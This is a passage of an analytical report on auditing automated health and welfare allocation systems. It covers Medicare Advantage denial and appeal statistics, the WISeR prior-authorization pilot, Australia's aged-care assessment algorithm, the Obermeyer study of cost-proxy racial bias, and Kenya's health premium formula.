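The complaint that opened the case put nH Predict's error rate at 90 percent because more than 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed. It also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 9,980 refusals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate for all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if the unchecked refusals were all right, to 99.98 percent, if they were all wrong.

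People who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused care. They may have stronger cases, a relative with time to fill in forms, or a hospital that wants to free up the bed. Insurers could also influence which refusals lead to appeals. The Senate report describes a UnitedHealthcare working group that met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. If an insurer used such a model to avoid refusals likely to be overturned on appeal, its appeal record would improve even if its other refusals were no better.

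In June 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General published two reports on refusals by 19 insurers in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the other two types of facility. The inspector general did not re-judge any cases for either report. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the figures. The last column below is based on the same reasoning as for the 10,000 refusals.

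| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Possible error rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |

Patients won appeals far more often when they were refused care in skilled nursing facilities than in long-term hospitals, but the lowest possible error rates for the two types of refusal are only about four percentage points apart. The data can't show which type was wrong more often.

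Even the lower limits depend on the assumption that each reversal corrected a mistake. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant those it gets, because any refusal it upholds goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there counts against the plan's public star rating. A doctor may also send a missing test result with the appeal, in which case the refusal may have been reasonable on the original paperwork. In Becker's report, AHIP complains that the inspector general ignored missing documents and other administrative reasons for refusals.

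Reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would help far more than collecting more appeal statistics. Suppose reviewers re-judge 200 of the 9,980 unappealed refusals and find 20 wrong. The error rate across all 10,000 refusals is then about 10 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 15 percent. Those 200 reviews narrow the range of possible error rates from nearly 100 percentage points to about 9. The sample would also show whether people who don't appeal have weaker cases or just less help.

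Re-reviewing decisions could also explain differences between groups. In June 2024 the insurers refused skilled nursing care to 40 percent of the nursing home residents who requested it, compared with 11 percent of other members. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, gives some of the insurers' reasons. Some insurers said that residents could get enough therapy in their own nursing homes, and others said that some residents were too impaired to take part in therapy. Either reason could be true of a particular resident, and somebody would have to read the files to find out. LeadingAge reports that the inspector general plans to do this for a sample of requests for care after a hospital stay.

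### When an appeal can't change the budget

Appeals also provide evidence of how large mistakes are, if the appeal body can set a new amount. Australia may lose some of this evidence under a plan for its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with lasting disabilities. Amendments to the scheme's Act in 2024 provided for budgets based on a standard needs assessment. Under the plan, which became public in December 2025, software would turn the assessment into a budget. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, could order a new assessment but could no longer change the budget. The final rules may differ.

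Suppose the software gives a man A$40,000 a year and the tribunal decides that he needs A$55,000. An auditor learns that the tribunal considers the budget A$15,000 too low, and can check similar cases for the same shortfall. If the tribunal can only order a new assessment, the auditor learns that something was wrong with the first one, but not how much it affected the budget. A new assessment can correct a wrong answer about whether he can dress himself, but not a formula that gives too few points for needing help to dress, because the same formula will process the new answers. People may also stop appealing if the tribunal can't give them what they need, and an auditor could mistake the fall in appeals for an improvement in the decisions.

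There is a reasonable case for the change, because tribunals can make a scheme less consistent, and the people who win larger budgets may be those with lawyers rather than those with the greatest needs. If the government makes the change for these reasons, it could recover the lost evidence by paying independent clinicians to set budgets for a random sample of participants, then publishing how those budgets differ from the official ones.

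### Human review as a safeguard

Payers often answer criticism of their software by saying that a person makes the final decision. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, reports that UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana all told the subcommittee that only human reviewers could issue final refusals. A reviewer can notice facts that the form has no box for, such as the steep stairs in the physiotherapy case, and can be asked to explain the decision. But the senators say that employees may have been under pressure to follow the software's recommendations. They cite media reports, which are not proof, that UnitedHealthcare set its reviewers performance goals for following those recommendations.

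Reviewers may defer to software even without such pressure. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no errors. Both studies tested diagnosis, and insurance reviewers may behave differently, but people working through a queue of requests are probably not much less inclined to defer.

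Removing the software wouldn't necessarily improve the decisions, since people caused many of the mistaken payment refusals in the 2022 review. The Senate report also describes internal tests of a UnitedHealthcare model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Reviewers worked faster and refused more requests during the tests. The company's minutes attributed the extra refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, or the reviewers may have been suspicious of requests the model hadn't approved. A blinded re-review of the extra refusals could have distinguished between these explanations.

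A payer can also directly measure how much reviewers defer to the software. For a random share of cases, it hides the software's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision, then shows it and lets the reviewer change the decision. If reviewers refuse 10 percent of requests before seeing the recommendation and 16 percent afterwards, the software is influencing them. Blinded clinicians can then judge whether the changes were improvements.

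### Wrong decisions and harm

A re-review can show that a refusal broke a standard, but not that it harmed the patient. In one case from 2019, an insurer refused an MRI scan for someone whose hand was still weak and painful five months after a fall. The doctors on the inspector general's panel judged the scan necessary and warned that delay could let muscles and ligaments retract. The insurer reversed the refusal on appeal. The doctors' prediction was sensible, but the review did not follow patients to check it. According to KFF, initial refusals in the 2026 reports delayed the requested care by five to six days on average. A delay that short could set back recovery for some patients but not others.

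Care that meets the coverage rules doesn't always improve health, either. The Senate report is highly critical of the insurers, but a note in it cites some studies in which Medicare Advantage patients received less care after leaving hospital and had equal or better outcomes, such as fewer returns to hospital. Those studies mostly used data from 2018 or earlier, and the Medicare Advantage patients may have been healthier to begin with.

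## Official investigations of two systems in use

Watchdogs and parliamentary committees usually investigate an allocation system because people have complained about it. They read contracts, internal emails and complaint files, and question the officials in charge, but they seldom re-judge individual cases. This works well for finding out whether decision letters went out, what the operators earn money for, and whether anyone could explain a result to the patient. But investigators rarely draw a random sample or follow anyone up, so they learn little about how often the decisions were wrong or what happened to the patients. Investigators examined both the Medicare pilot WISeR and Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool in this way in 2026.

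### How Medicare pays the WISeR companies

Six private companies, one for each state in the pilot, review requests for 13 services. Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews but pays these companies a percentage of the savings. Hanson quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that CMS calculates the pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company therefore earns money only from refusals.

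CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the safeguards. A clinician with relevant expertise must review each refusal, but software can approve a request alone, and CMS wants it to do so wherever possible. The company bears the cost of every resubmission but gets at most one payment per patient. CMS audits the decisions, lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, and may drop a company that is often wrong. A company also loses its fee if a refusal is overturned on appeal.

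Suppose a company's share is 10 percent and a steroid injection costs Medicare $1,000. If the company refuses the request and the doctor gives up, the company earns $100. If the doctor resubmits and the company then approves, it has paid for two reviews and earned nothing. The cost of resubmissions therefore protects patients whose doctors have the staff to resubmit much more than it protects other patients.

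The rule that the company loses its fee after an appeal has a similar gap, because nobody can appeal until the doctor has treated the patient and Medicare has refused the claim. Before the treatment, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. If the patient can't risk the bill and goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the company presumably keeps its fee.

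The quality adjustment is also small. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that sued CMS for the pilot's records, found in CMS's reporting guide that low scores cut a company's pay by 5 to 10 percent. If wrongful refusals raised a company's fees by 15 percent, the fees would still be 3.5 percent above their original level after the largest cut (1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035). The threat of removal from the pilot may deter companies more, if they believe CMS would carry it out.

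None of this proves that any company refused care to make money. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, an approach that would have earned it nothing.

### The released records

EFF's lawsuit has produced about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints, as well as letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson describes the letters, which became public on 27 October 2026.

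| Company and state | What CMS complained of | What the company replied |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February: 459 cases awaiting a decision letter | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February: no decision letters to doctors or patients, and possibly no adequate way of handling complaints | Had joined about a month after the others; the faults were technical and didn't affect clinical review; it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
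| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March: blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February: online portal, due on 5 January, still not working by an extended deadline of 5 February | No reply in the release |

CMS also threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments and demanded a plan to correct the problems. EFF reports that Virtix also had to submit one.

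The letters are good evidence of a broken process, partly because CMS had little reason to make its own pilot look bad. The replies deserve more caution. Zyter may be right that its faults did not affect clinical review, but an auditor would want to see the decision log before accepting that.

CMS says that companies should answer within 72 hours, but EFF found from the internal status reports that a significant number of requests took longer. One went unanswered for 83 days. The companies only began accepting requests on 5 January, so that doctor was still waiting in late March.

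Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, initially approved about 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites the Washington Post for the Texas figures and adds that private Medicare plans often approve more than 90 percent.

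These refusal rates are not error rates. CMS chose the services because it suspected that doctors overused them, so a competent reviewer should refuse more of these requests than of requests in general. The figures also count requests rather than patients, so a patient whose doctor resubmits twice could add three refusals. The states are not fully comparable either, because those without a Medicare coverage policy on skin substitutes (grafts for wounds that won't heal) leave these grafts out of the pilot.

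In the Texas figures, 38 of every 100 requests failed at the first stage, and physician reviewers then approved 22 of those 38, or 58 percent. If software did the initial screening, this suggests the reviewers did not simply confirm its refusals. But some of the 22 may have been approved because the patient's doctor sent in a missing document, so the reviewers may never have disagreed with the software.

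### Complaints as evidence

Doctors in Ohio filled in a feedback form about Innovaccer in March 2026. One described three patients crying at the bedside while they waited for an answer about a procedure that stabilises a fractured vertebra with cement. Another had cancelled operations while waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes on the claim.

Complaints like these can show that something happened, and often how, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many doctors had no trouble and didn't fill out the form. They could overstate or understate the problem. Doctors lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so they have a reason to complain even about correct refusals, but a patient who gives up may never complain to anyone.

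Some complaints describe a feature that affects everyone, and an auditor can check these without sampling cases. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, reports that in Washington only the employee who submitted a request could follow it on Virtix's portal, so a request was stuck whenever that person was away. An auditor could verify this by looking at the portal. The report also relays hospitals' complaints that refusals were often inconsistent with the clinical criteria. Because that claim is about frequency, checking it would require a blinded re-review of randomly chosen refusals.

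The Cantwell report's main evidence is an April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Hospitals had hired staff to handle the paperwork, and said they increasingly scheduled patients based on when approval arrived rather than how badly the patients needed care. The University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days for an answer, whether or not the request was urgent, and had almost 100 patients waiting for steroid injections.

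These figures are useful but rough, because Cantwell opposes the pilot and the 16 hospitals may not be typical. The report's text also gives two weeks and four to eight weeks as times to approval, while its table gives them as times to complete the procedure. The report puts the university's approval times before the pilot at one day for urgent requests and three days for others, although traditional Medicare mostly didn't require approval for these services. These times match the deadlines that the report attributes to CMS, so they may be targets rather than measurements. The figure of 15 to 20 days is more informative because it is far longer than the three-day deadline, whatever the approval times were before the pilot.

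The report also describes one patient, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his steroid injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. He couldn't drive or leave the house while he waited, and after the injection he could walk again. Back pain comes and goes, so the injection may not explain all of his improvement, but the wait quite likely prolonged his pain. His case doesn't show how many others had the same experience.

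### What caused the delays

The pilot was rushed, and it introduced a new approval requirement, new software and an unusual way of paying reviewers at the same time. Any of these could have delayed care.

The approval requirement adds a wait even when the process works as intended. CMS allows three days to answer a normal request, and longer if the doctor sends it through a regular Medicare contractor, which has to forward it. These time limits could explain a delay of several days but not one of several weeks.

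The best-documented explanation for the problems is a rushed start. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, although doctors and Innovaccer had warned that this was too soon. Unfinished systems could explain the missing portals and unsent letters. All six companies worked under the same approval requirement and payment design, but the released letters went to only four of them, so some difference between the companies must explain part of the trouble. Readiness is an obvious candidate. If it were the whole explanation, the delays should have faded as the systems improved. Zyter said it was on time by the end of February, but the University of Washington was still waiting 15 to 20 days in late April, and Innovaccer was still missing features that month. Monthly response times for the rest of 2026 would show whether the delays were temporary.

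Paying reviewers based on savings is more likely to produce refusals than slow answers, though a refusal adds to the patient's total wait if the doctor has to try again. The mailman waited at least 23 days for the first answer, which was a refusal, and another 26 days for it to be reversed. A profit motive might explain the refusal, but it less easily explains the 23-day wait. To test the effect of payment, CMS could send a random share of requests to reviewers who get the same fee whatever they decide.

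The records contain less about the AI than about anything else. EFF asked CMS for tests of the software's accuracy and bias, and says that important questions about these systems remain open. In Ohio, there is reason to doubt that the software's judgments caused the delays. If Innovaccer was still approving everything automatically in March, doctors there were waiting weeks for answers that required no judgment. Elsewhere, the software could have caused delays indirectly by passing too many requests to too few clinicians. Three timestamps for each case would help an auditor locate the delay: when the software produced its result, when a clinician opened the file, and when the letter went out. If the software took seconds and the file then sat unopened for 18 days, the auditor would look at how many cases the software flagged and how many clinicians the company employed.

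A comparison with states outside the pilot can't separate these causes either, because the pilot states got all of them together.

### WISeR in Congress

The GAO's main finding about WISeR, issued on 12 May 2026, is that the pilot counts as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The GAO also found that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The main finding is not evidence that the pilot helped or harmed patients, since a pilot can violate the submission requirement and still lead to good decisions.

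The GAO's conclusion allowed opponents to seek a vote on repeal, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up. In June, a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing the ban stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents can try again to block funding in the next spending bill.

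The pilot could also grow. CMS postponed two services in April, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare. A planning document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. CMS currently excludes emergency care and services where delay would pose a substantial risk, but a 20-day wait for some of these additions could do much more harm than the same wait for a steroid injection.

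### The Australian tool and its hidden layer

In Australia, the dispute is about a formula whose results assessors must accept. The Integrated Assessment Tool determines a person's home care class in three layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well existing help meets their needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help.

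About two weeks before the tool took effect in November 2025, an official explained in an email that the Aged Care Rules spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) later released the email under freedom of information law. Because the equations are missing, an auditor who has only the published Rules can't recompute everyone's result. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the national audit office (ANAO), calls the tool a rules-based algorithm. That is accurate in the sense that the tool applies fixed rules to each person, but some of its weights were probably learned, since regression equations normally get their weights from data and the department says it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments.

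The department told assessors that they could override the result only to recommend either short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. They couldn't move someone from class 3 to class 4, and there was no exception for First Nations people. The override button stayed in the software, which asks assessors for a reason when they use it. The department said it would monitor use that didn't follow the guidance. An auditor should ask for the override records, because each attempt to change a class shows that a trained assessor disagreed with the formula.

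The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports a Senate hearing at which officials defended this arrangement. They said the assessor's decision is to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately and then run the algorithm. They couldn't say how many times the staff who sign off decisions had challenged a result. They also confirmed that the algorithm ignores anything assessors type in the form's free-text boxes. For example, a note that a woman's stairs are steep can affect her support plan but not her budget.

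### The case for consistency

The department mainly argues that the old system treated similar people differently. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the senators that the result often depended on where people lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20 to 25 percent of home care packages at the highest level, but up to 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

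The range from 20 to 60 percent is hard to explain without some inconsistency between assessors, although part of it could reflect older or sicker populations. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people also leave money unspent when they can't find a care worker. The concern is still serious because, with a limited budget, a generous assessor in one town leaves less for everyone else.

Budgets can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose two women each need A$40,000 a year. Under the old system, one gets A$30,000 and the other A$50,000, depending on the assessor. A formula that gives both A$30,000 is consistent but leaves both short of money. The formula's mistake would also affect everyone like them across the country, whereas different assessors' mistakes might partly cancel out.

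To show that the formula is accurate as well as consistent, the department relies on a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments and on more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data at the department's request, and its report, which is among the released documents, is much more cautious than the department's use of the trial suggests. The consultants judged whether the data were suitable for building a classification, but did not examine the classification itself. They assumed the classification would at first run alongside existing funding decisions, and called it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. An important consideration for them was that a person might still make the final decision. Whether the system could work without that person was outside their scope, and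 they urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

The consultants also found gaps in the data. Assessors completed the depression scale and two incontinence scales for under 3 percent of participants each (fewer than about 660 people), probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for those tests. Assessors very rarely tested memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. A formula fitted to these data could work well for people with bad knees but poorly for people with dementia, and an average over all 22,002 assessments might not reveal the difference.

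Aged Care Guide reports that the Senate heard evidence that nobody trialled the algorithm before its introduction. This may be consistent with the department's account, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied data for the formula rather than testing the final formula with binding results. A smaller trial in 2022 used actors in place of older people, and assessors could still override the results.

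### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the department's administration of the system unreasonable in a report of 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that public information didn't adequately explain how answers turn into results, and that the department hadn't complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients. One called for a route to review, explanations in plain language and public access to algorithms, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman also said the department introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment, according to the Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026).

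The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. In the email about the third layer, the official had written that the tool was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right. The formula is simple enough for an expert to check, but the department didn't publish information about it until 6 October 2026, eleven months after the tool took effect. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but couldn't yet say whether outsiders could use it to reproduce the tool's results. Independent statisticians could test this by taking the answers from a few hundred real assessments and seeing whether they arrive at the same classes as the tool.

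The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so it produced no error rate. The Weekly Times reports that the Ombudsman said the tool had produced unfair outcomes, a conclusion that a handful of cases can support. The minister, Sam Rae, expected about half a million assessments this year. The Ombudsman's findings are consistent with an error rate of 1 percent, which would affect about 5,000 people, or 20 percent, which would affect about 100,000.

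The patient group MND Australia anticipated this problem in April. In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), it welcomed the investigation but warned that investigators could miss the central issue if they looked only at complaints and not at the algorithm. People can complain about a late letter or a rude assessor because they notice them, but few would notice that a formula gives too little weight to their illness, particularly if they don't know the formula. Reviews have a related weakness. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers changed 132 decisions and upheld 92, but, as with Medicare appeals, these figures don't give an error rate.

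The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, and the government accepted six. It did not adopt the most important one, which would let the staff who sign off a decision replace it when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The government instead plans to start an escalation route on 11 January 2027 for people whose complex conditions the tool can't properly assess. If an assessor advises that the tool is unsuitable for someone, a department official can agree to another method. A woman with ordinary arthritis whose assessor thinks her budget is too low would probably not qualify.

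Rae accepted that the system "is not always getting it right" but said that it was fairer, faster and more accurate than the old one. The claim about speed is the easiest to check. Rae said that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as 10 months, which compares a typical wait now with one of the longest waits before. The ANAO gives a better baseline, an average of 53.5 days in October 2025 for assessments outside hospitals, though an average isn't directly comparable with a median. Waits have probably fallen, but by much less than Rae's comparison implies. The algorithm may not have caused the fall, since the government had also signed A$1.5 billion of new contracts with assessment organisations. An assessment is also only one stage of the wait. Rae said that urgent home care packages were arriving in under a month and high-priority ones in just over a month,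 but those figures exclude everyone with a lower priority.

### The Senate committee and the 2027 review

A Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home in late November 2026. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) says the committee recommended letting clinicians override the algorithm and reviewing how much older people pay towards their care. Opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill to restore the override.

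According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the committee also found that flawed scoring causes severe delays and forces people into hospital or residential care too early. This claim is much stronger than any the Ombudsman made, because it concerns what happened to people and why. Submissions and hearings can establish that some people went into hospital after receiving too little help. To show that the scoring caused this, the committee would need to know how many similar people would have gone into hospital under the old system.

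A simple count of admissions can't settle this, because too much else changed at the same time. The inquiry's terms, listed in the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program*, include prices, financial hardship and the shortage of providers in remote areas. A woman might enter a residential home because her class was too low, because she couldn't afford her share of the cost or because no care worker would drive to her town. The Inspector-General of Aged Care argues in *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry* (2026) that flaws in the design of the whole programme undermine its purpose. If so, better scoring would remove only some of the harm.

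An override would also leave the formula unchanged. It could help people whose assessors recognise a bad result and are willing to challenge it, but it would bring back some of the variation between assessors that the department wanted to remove. A payer could limit that variation by requiring written reasons and a second opinion for each change. It could then use those reasons to correct the formula.

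The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. It could measure what the Ombudsman did not. Aged Care Insite points out that no studies show how well the assessments predict which services people go on to use or what happens to them, and warns that the algorithm may systematically give people less than experts would.

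According to the same article, the tool's errors compound because it includes 11 separate clinical tests, each with its own error rate. If an assessor used all 11 and each was independently right 95 percent of the time, all 11 would be right for only 57 percent of people (0.95^11 ≈ 0.57). This calculation overstates the problem, because assessors use several of the tests on very few people and many errors would not move anyone into a different class. To find out how often errors change a person's class, the reviewers could have two assessors separately interview the same few hundred people and count how many people the tool puts in two different classes. About 24 percent of assessments take place by phone, so some of the second interviews should be in person.

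## Comparing a model's output with measured need or income

An auditor can calculate how often an allocation system is wrong by comparing its output for each of many people with a separate measurement of whatever the output should track. Complaint files don't show this rate. For a model used to select patients for extra nursing, the measurement could be diagnoses and blood tests, and for one that predicts income, a detailed household survey. The auditor then checks the errors overall, by group, and by how ill or poor people are. No clinician has to re-judge each file, so the method can cover tens of thousands of people. The two best-known examples concern learned models, though the method would also work for fixed rules.

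### Error rates and calibration

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 invented households into poor and not poor, and a survey shows which of them really are poor.

| | Model says poor | Model says not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually poor | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Actually not poor | 90 | 510 | 600 |

The exclusion error is the share of poor households that the model misses, and the inclusion error is the share of other households that it wrongly counts as poor:

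Exclusion error = 160 ÷ 400 = 40 percent

Inclusion error = 90 ÷ 600 = 15 percent

Some researchers instead divide the 90 by the 330 households that the model classifies as poor, which gives 27 percent, so it helps to check which definition a report uses.

The auditor then repeats the calculation for each group. If 100 of the 400 poor households have electricity, and the model misses 70 of them and 90 of the other 300, the exclusion error is 70 percent for households with electricity and 30 percent for those without.

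If the model produces a score, the auditor can also check calibration by group. People with the same score should have the same average need, whichever group they belong to:

E[need | score, group A] = E[need | score, group B]

Here E means the average. If people in group A are sicker than people in group B with the same score, people in group A have to be sicker to get the same help.

Calibration describes how well a model's scores match the measured need of the people who received them, while the exclusion error is calculated only among people in need, using the scores they got. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as Kenya's does.

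### Cost as a proxy for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the founding study of this kind, examined a commercial model that US hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The model uses a year of insurance claims to give each patient a risk score for the following year. Race is not one of its inputs. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked patients' doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

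The researchers had the model's inputs and scores, and knew what its developers had trained it to predict. They linked the scores to the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. The programme could have distorted this comparison by making its patients much healthier, but the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect.

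This happened because the model predicted cost, and it did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so accurate predictions of cost understated their needs. All of the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suggest difficulties with transport, work and child care, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination.

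The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading models, including this one, but only by how well they predicted cost, so its test could not reveal the problem. The developer's choice to predict cost was defensible, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But the researchers point out that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase spending on primary care.

To estimate how many patients the bias affected, the researchers simulated swaps between patients. They replaced a White patient just above the 97th-percentile cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A better model would probably not raise it that far, because the swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict.

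The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted, and their results give a more realistic idea of what a developer could achieve. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
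| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the model found fewer of the most expensive patients.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, 18.3 percent would have been Black. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

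### Replications and disputes since 2019

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on an experimental version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They hoped to include the improvement in a later release. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

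Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found a similar bias in models they trained on a national US survey. Their study and the manufacturer's analysis are the strongest replications because they used data from different patients. Several later papers reanalysed the artificial data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. These papers are useful for comparing methods but add little evidence that the bias exists elsewhere.

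Researchers disagree about whether developers should change what a model predicts or the information it uses. The Algorithmic Bias Playbook, a later guide by Obermeyer and co-authors, advises developers to concentrate on what the model predicts, because a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the inputs matter too. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 facts about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

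More information made the first model worse because higher past cost can be a good sign of higher future cost but a poor sign of greater need. If two patients have the same recorded illnesses but one cost twice as much last year, that patient may just have had an easier time getting to a doctor. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that are linear in the extra input. If that input is correlated in opposite directions with the proxy and the real target, after accounting for the other inputs, adding it makes predictions of the real target worse. The Playbook is still right that the smaller model is biased, but an insurer that has only cost data could make its model less biased.

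The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record, as Jeong and colleagues found with anaemia and diabetes, so the comparison may have understated the gap in health. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) also calls the measure imperfect. The paper uses it as the reference and finds that cost misclassifies patients in the programme at quite different rates from those outside it. An auditor who corrected everyone's cost data by the same amount would therefore get at least one group wrong.

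Even a perfect measure of need would not show who benefits most from extra nursing, because some of the sickest patients may be too ill for it to help. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume patients with greater need benefit more, and their study did not test this assumption.

Checking for a bad target doesn't have to take a huge dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which compares how models learn from different groups' data. With a sample of 1,024 patients, the method could identify which of three targets, including total cost and active chronic conditions, led to the least bias.

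### Rebuilding Kenya's premium formula

In Kenya, the model's accuracy was more controversial than its target. Lighthouse Reports, the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published their investigation of the Social Health Authority's income model in May 2026. They rebuilt the model because they never had the original.

The government had published a formula in March 2024, but it referred only to unnamed household and individual "indicators". Africa Uncensored asked for the details in August 2025 under Kenya's access to information law. The authority did not answer until the national Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it disclosed the 43 variables, the type of regression and the training data, which came from a 2021 survey of about 17,000 households. It withheld the weights, so the reporters got the survey data from the national statistics bureau and worked out their own weights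 by fitting the regression to that data.

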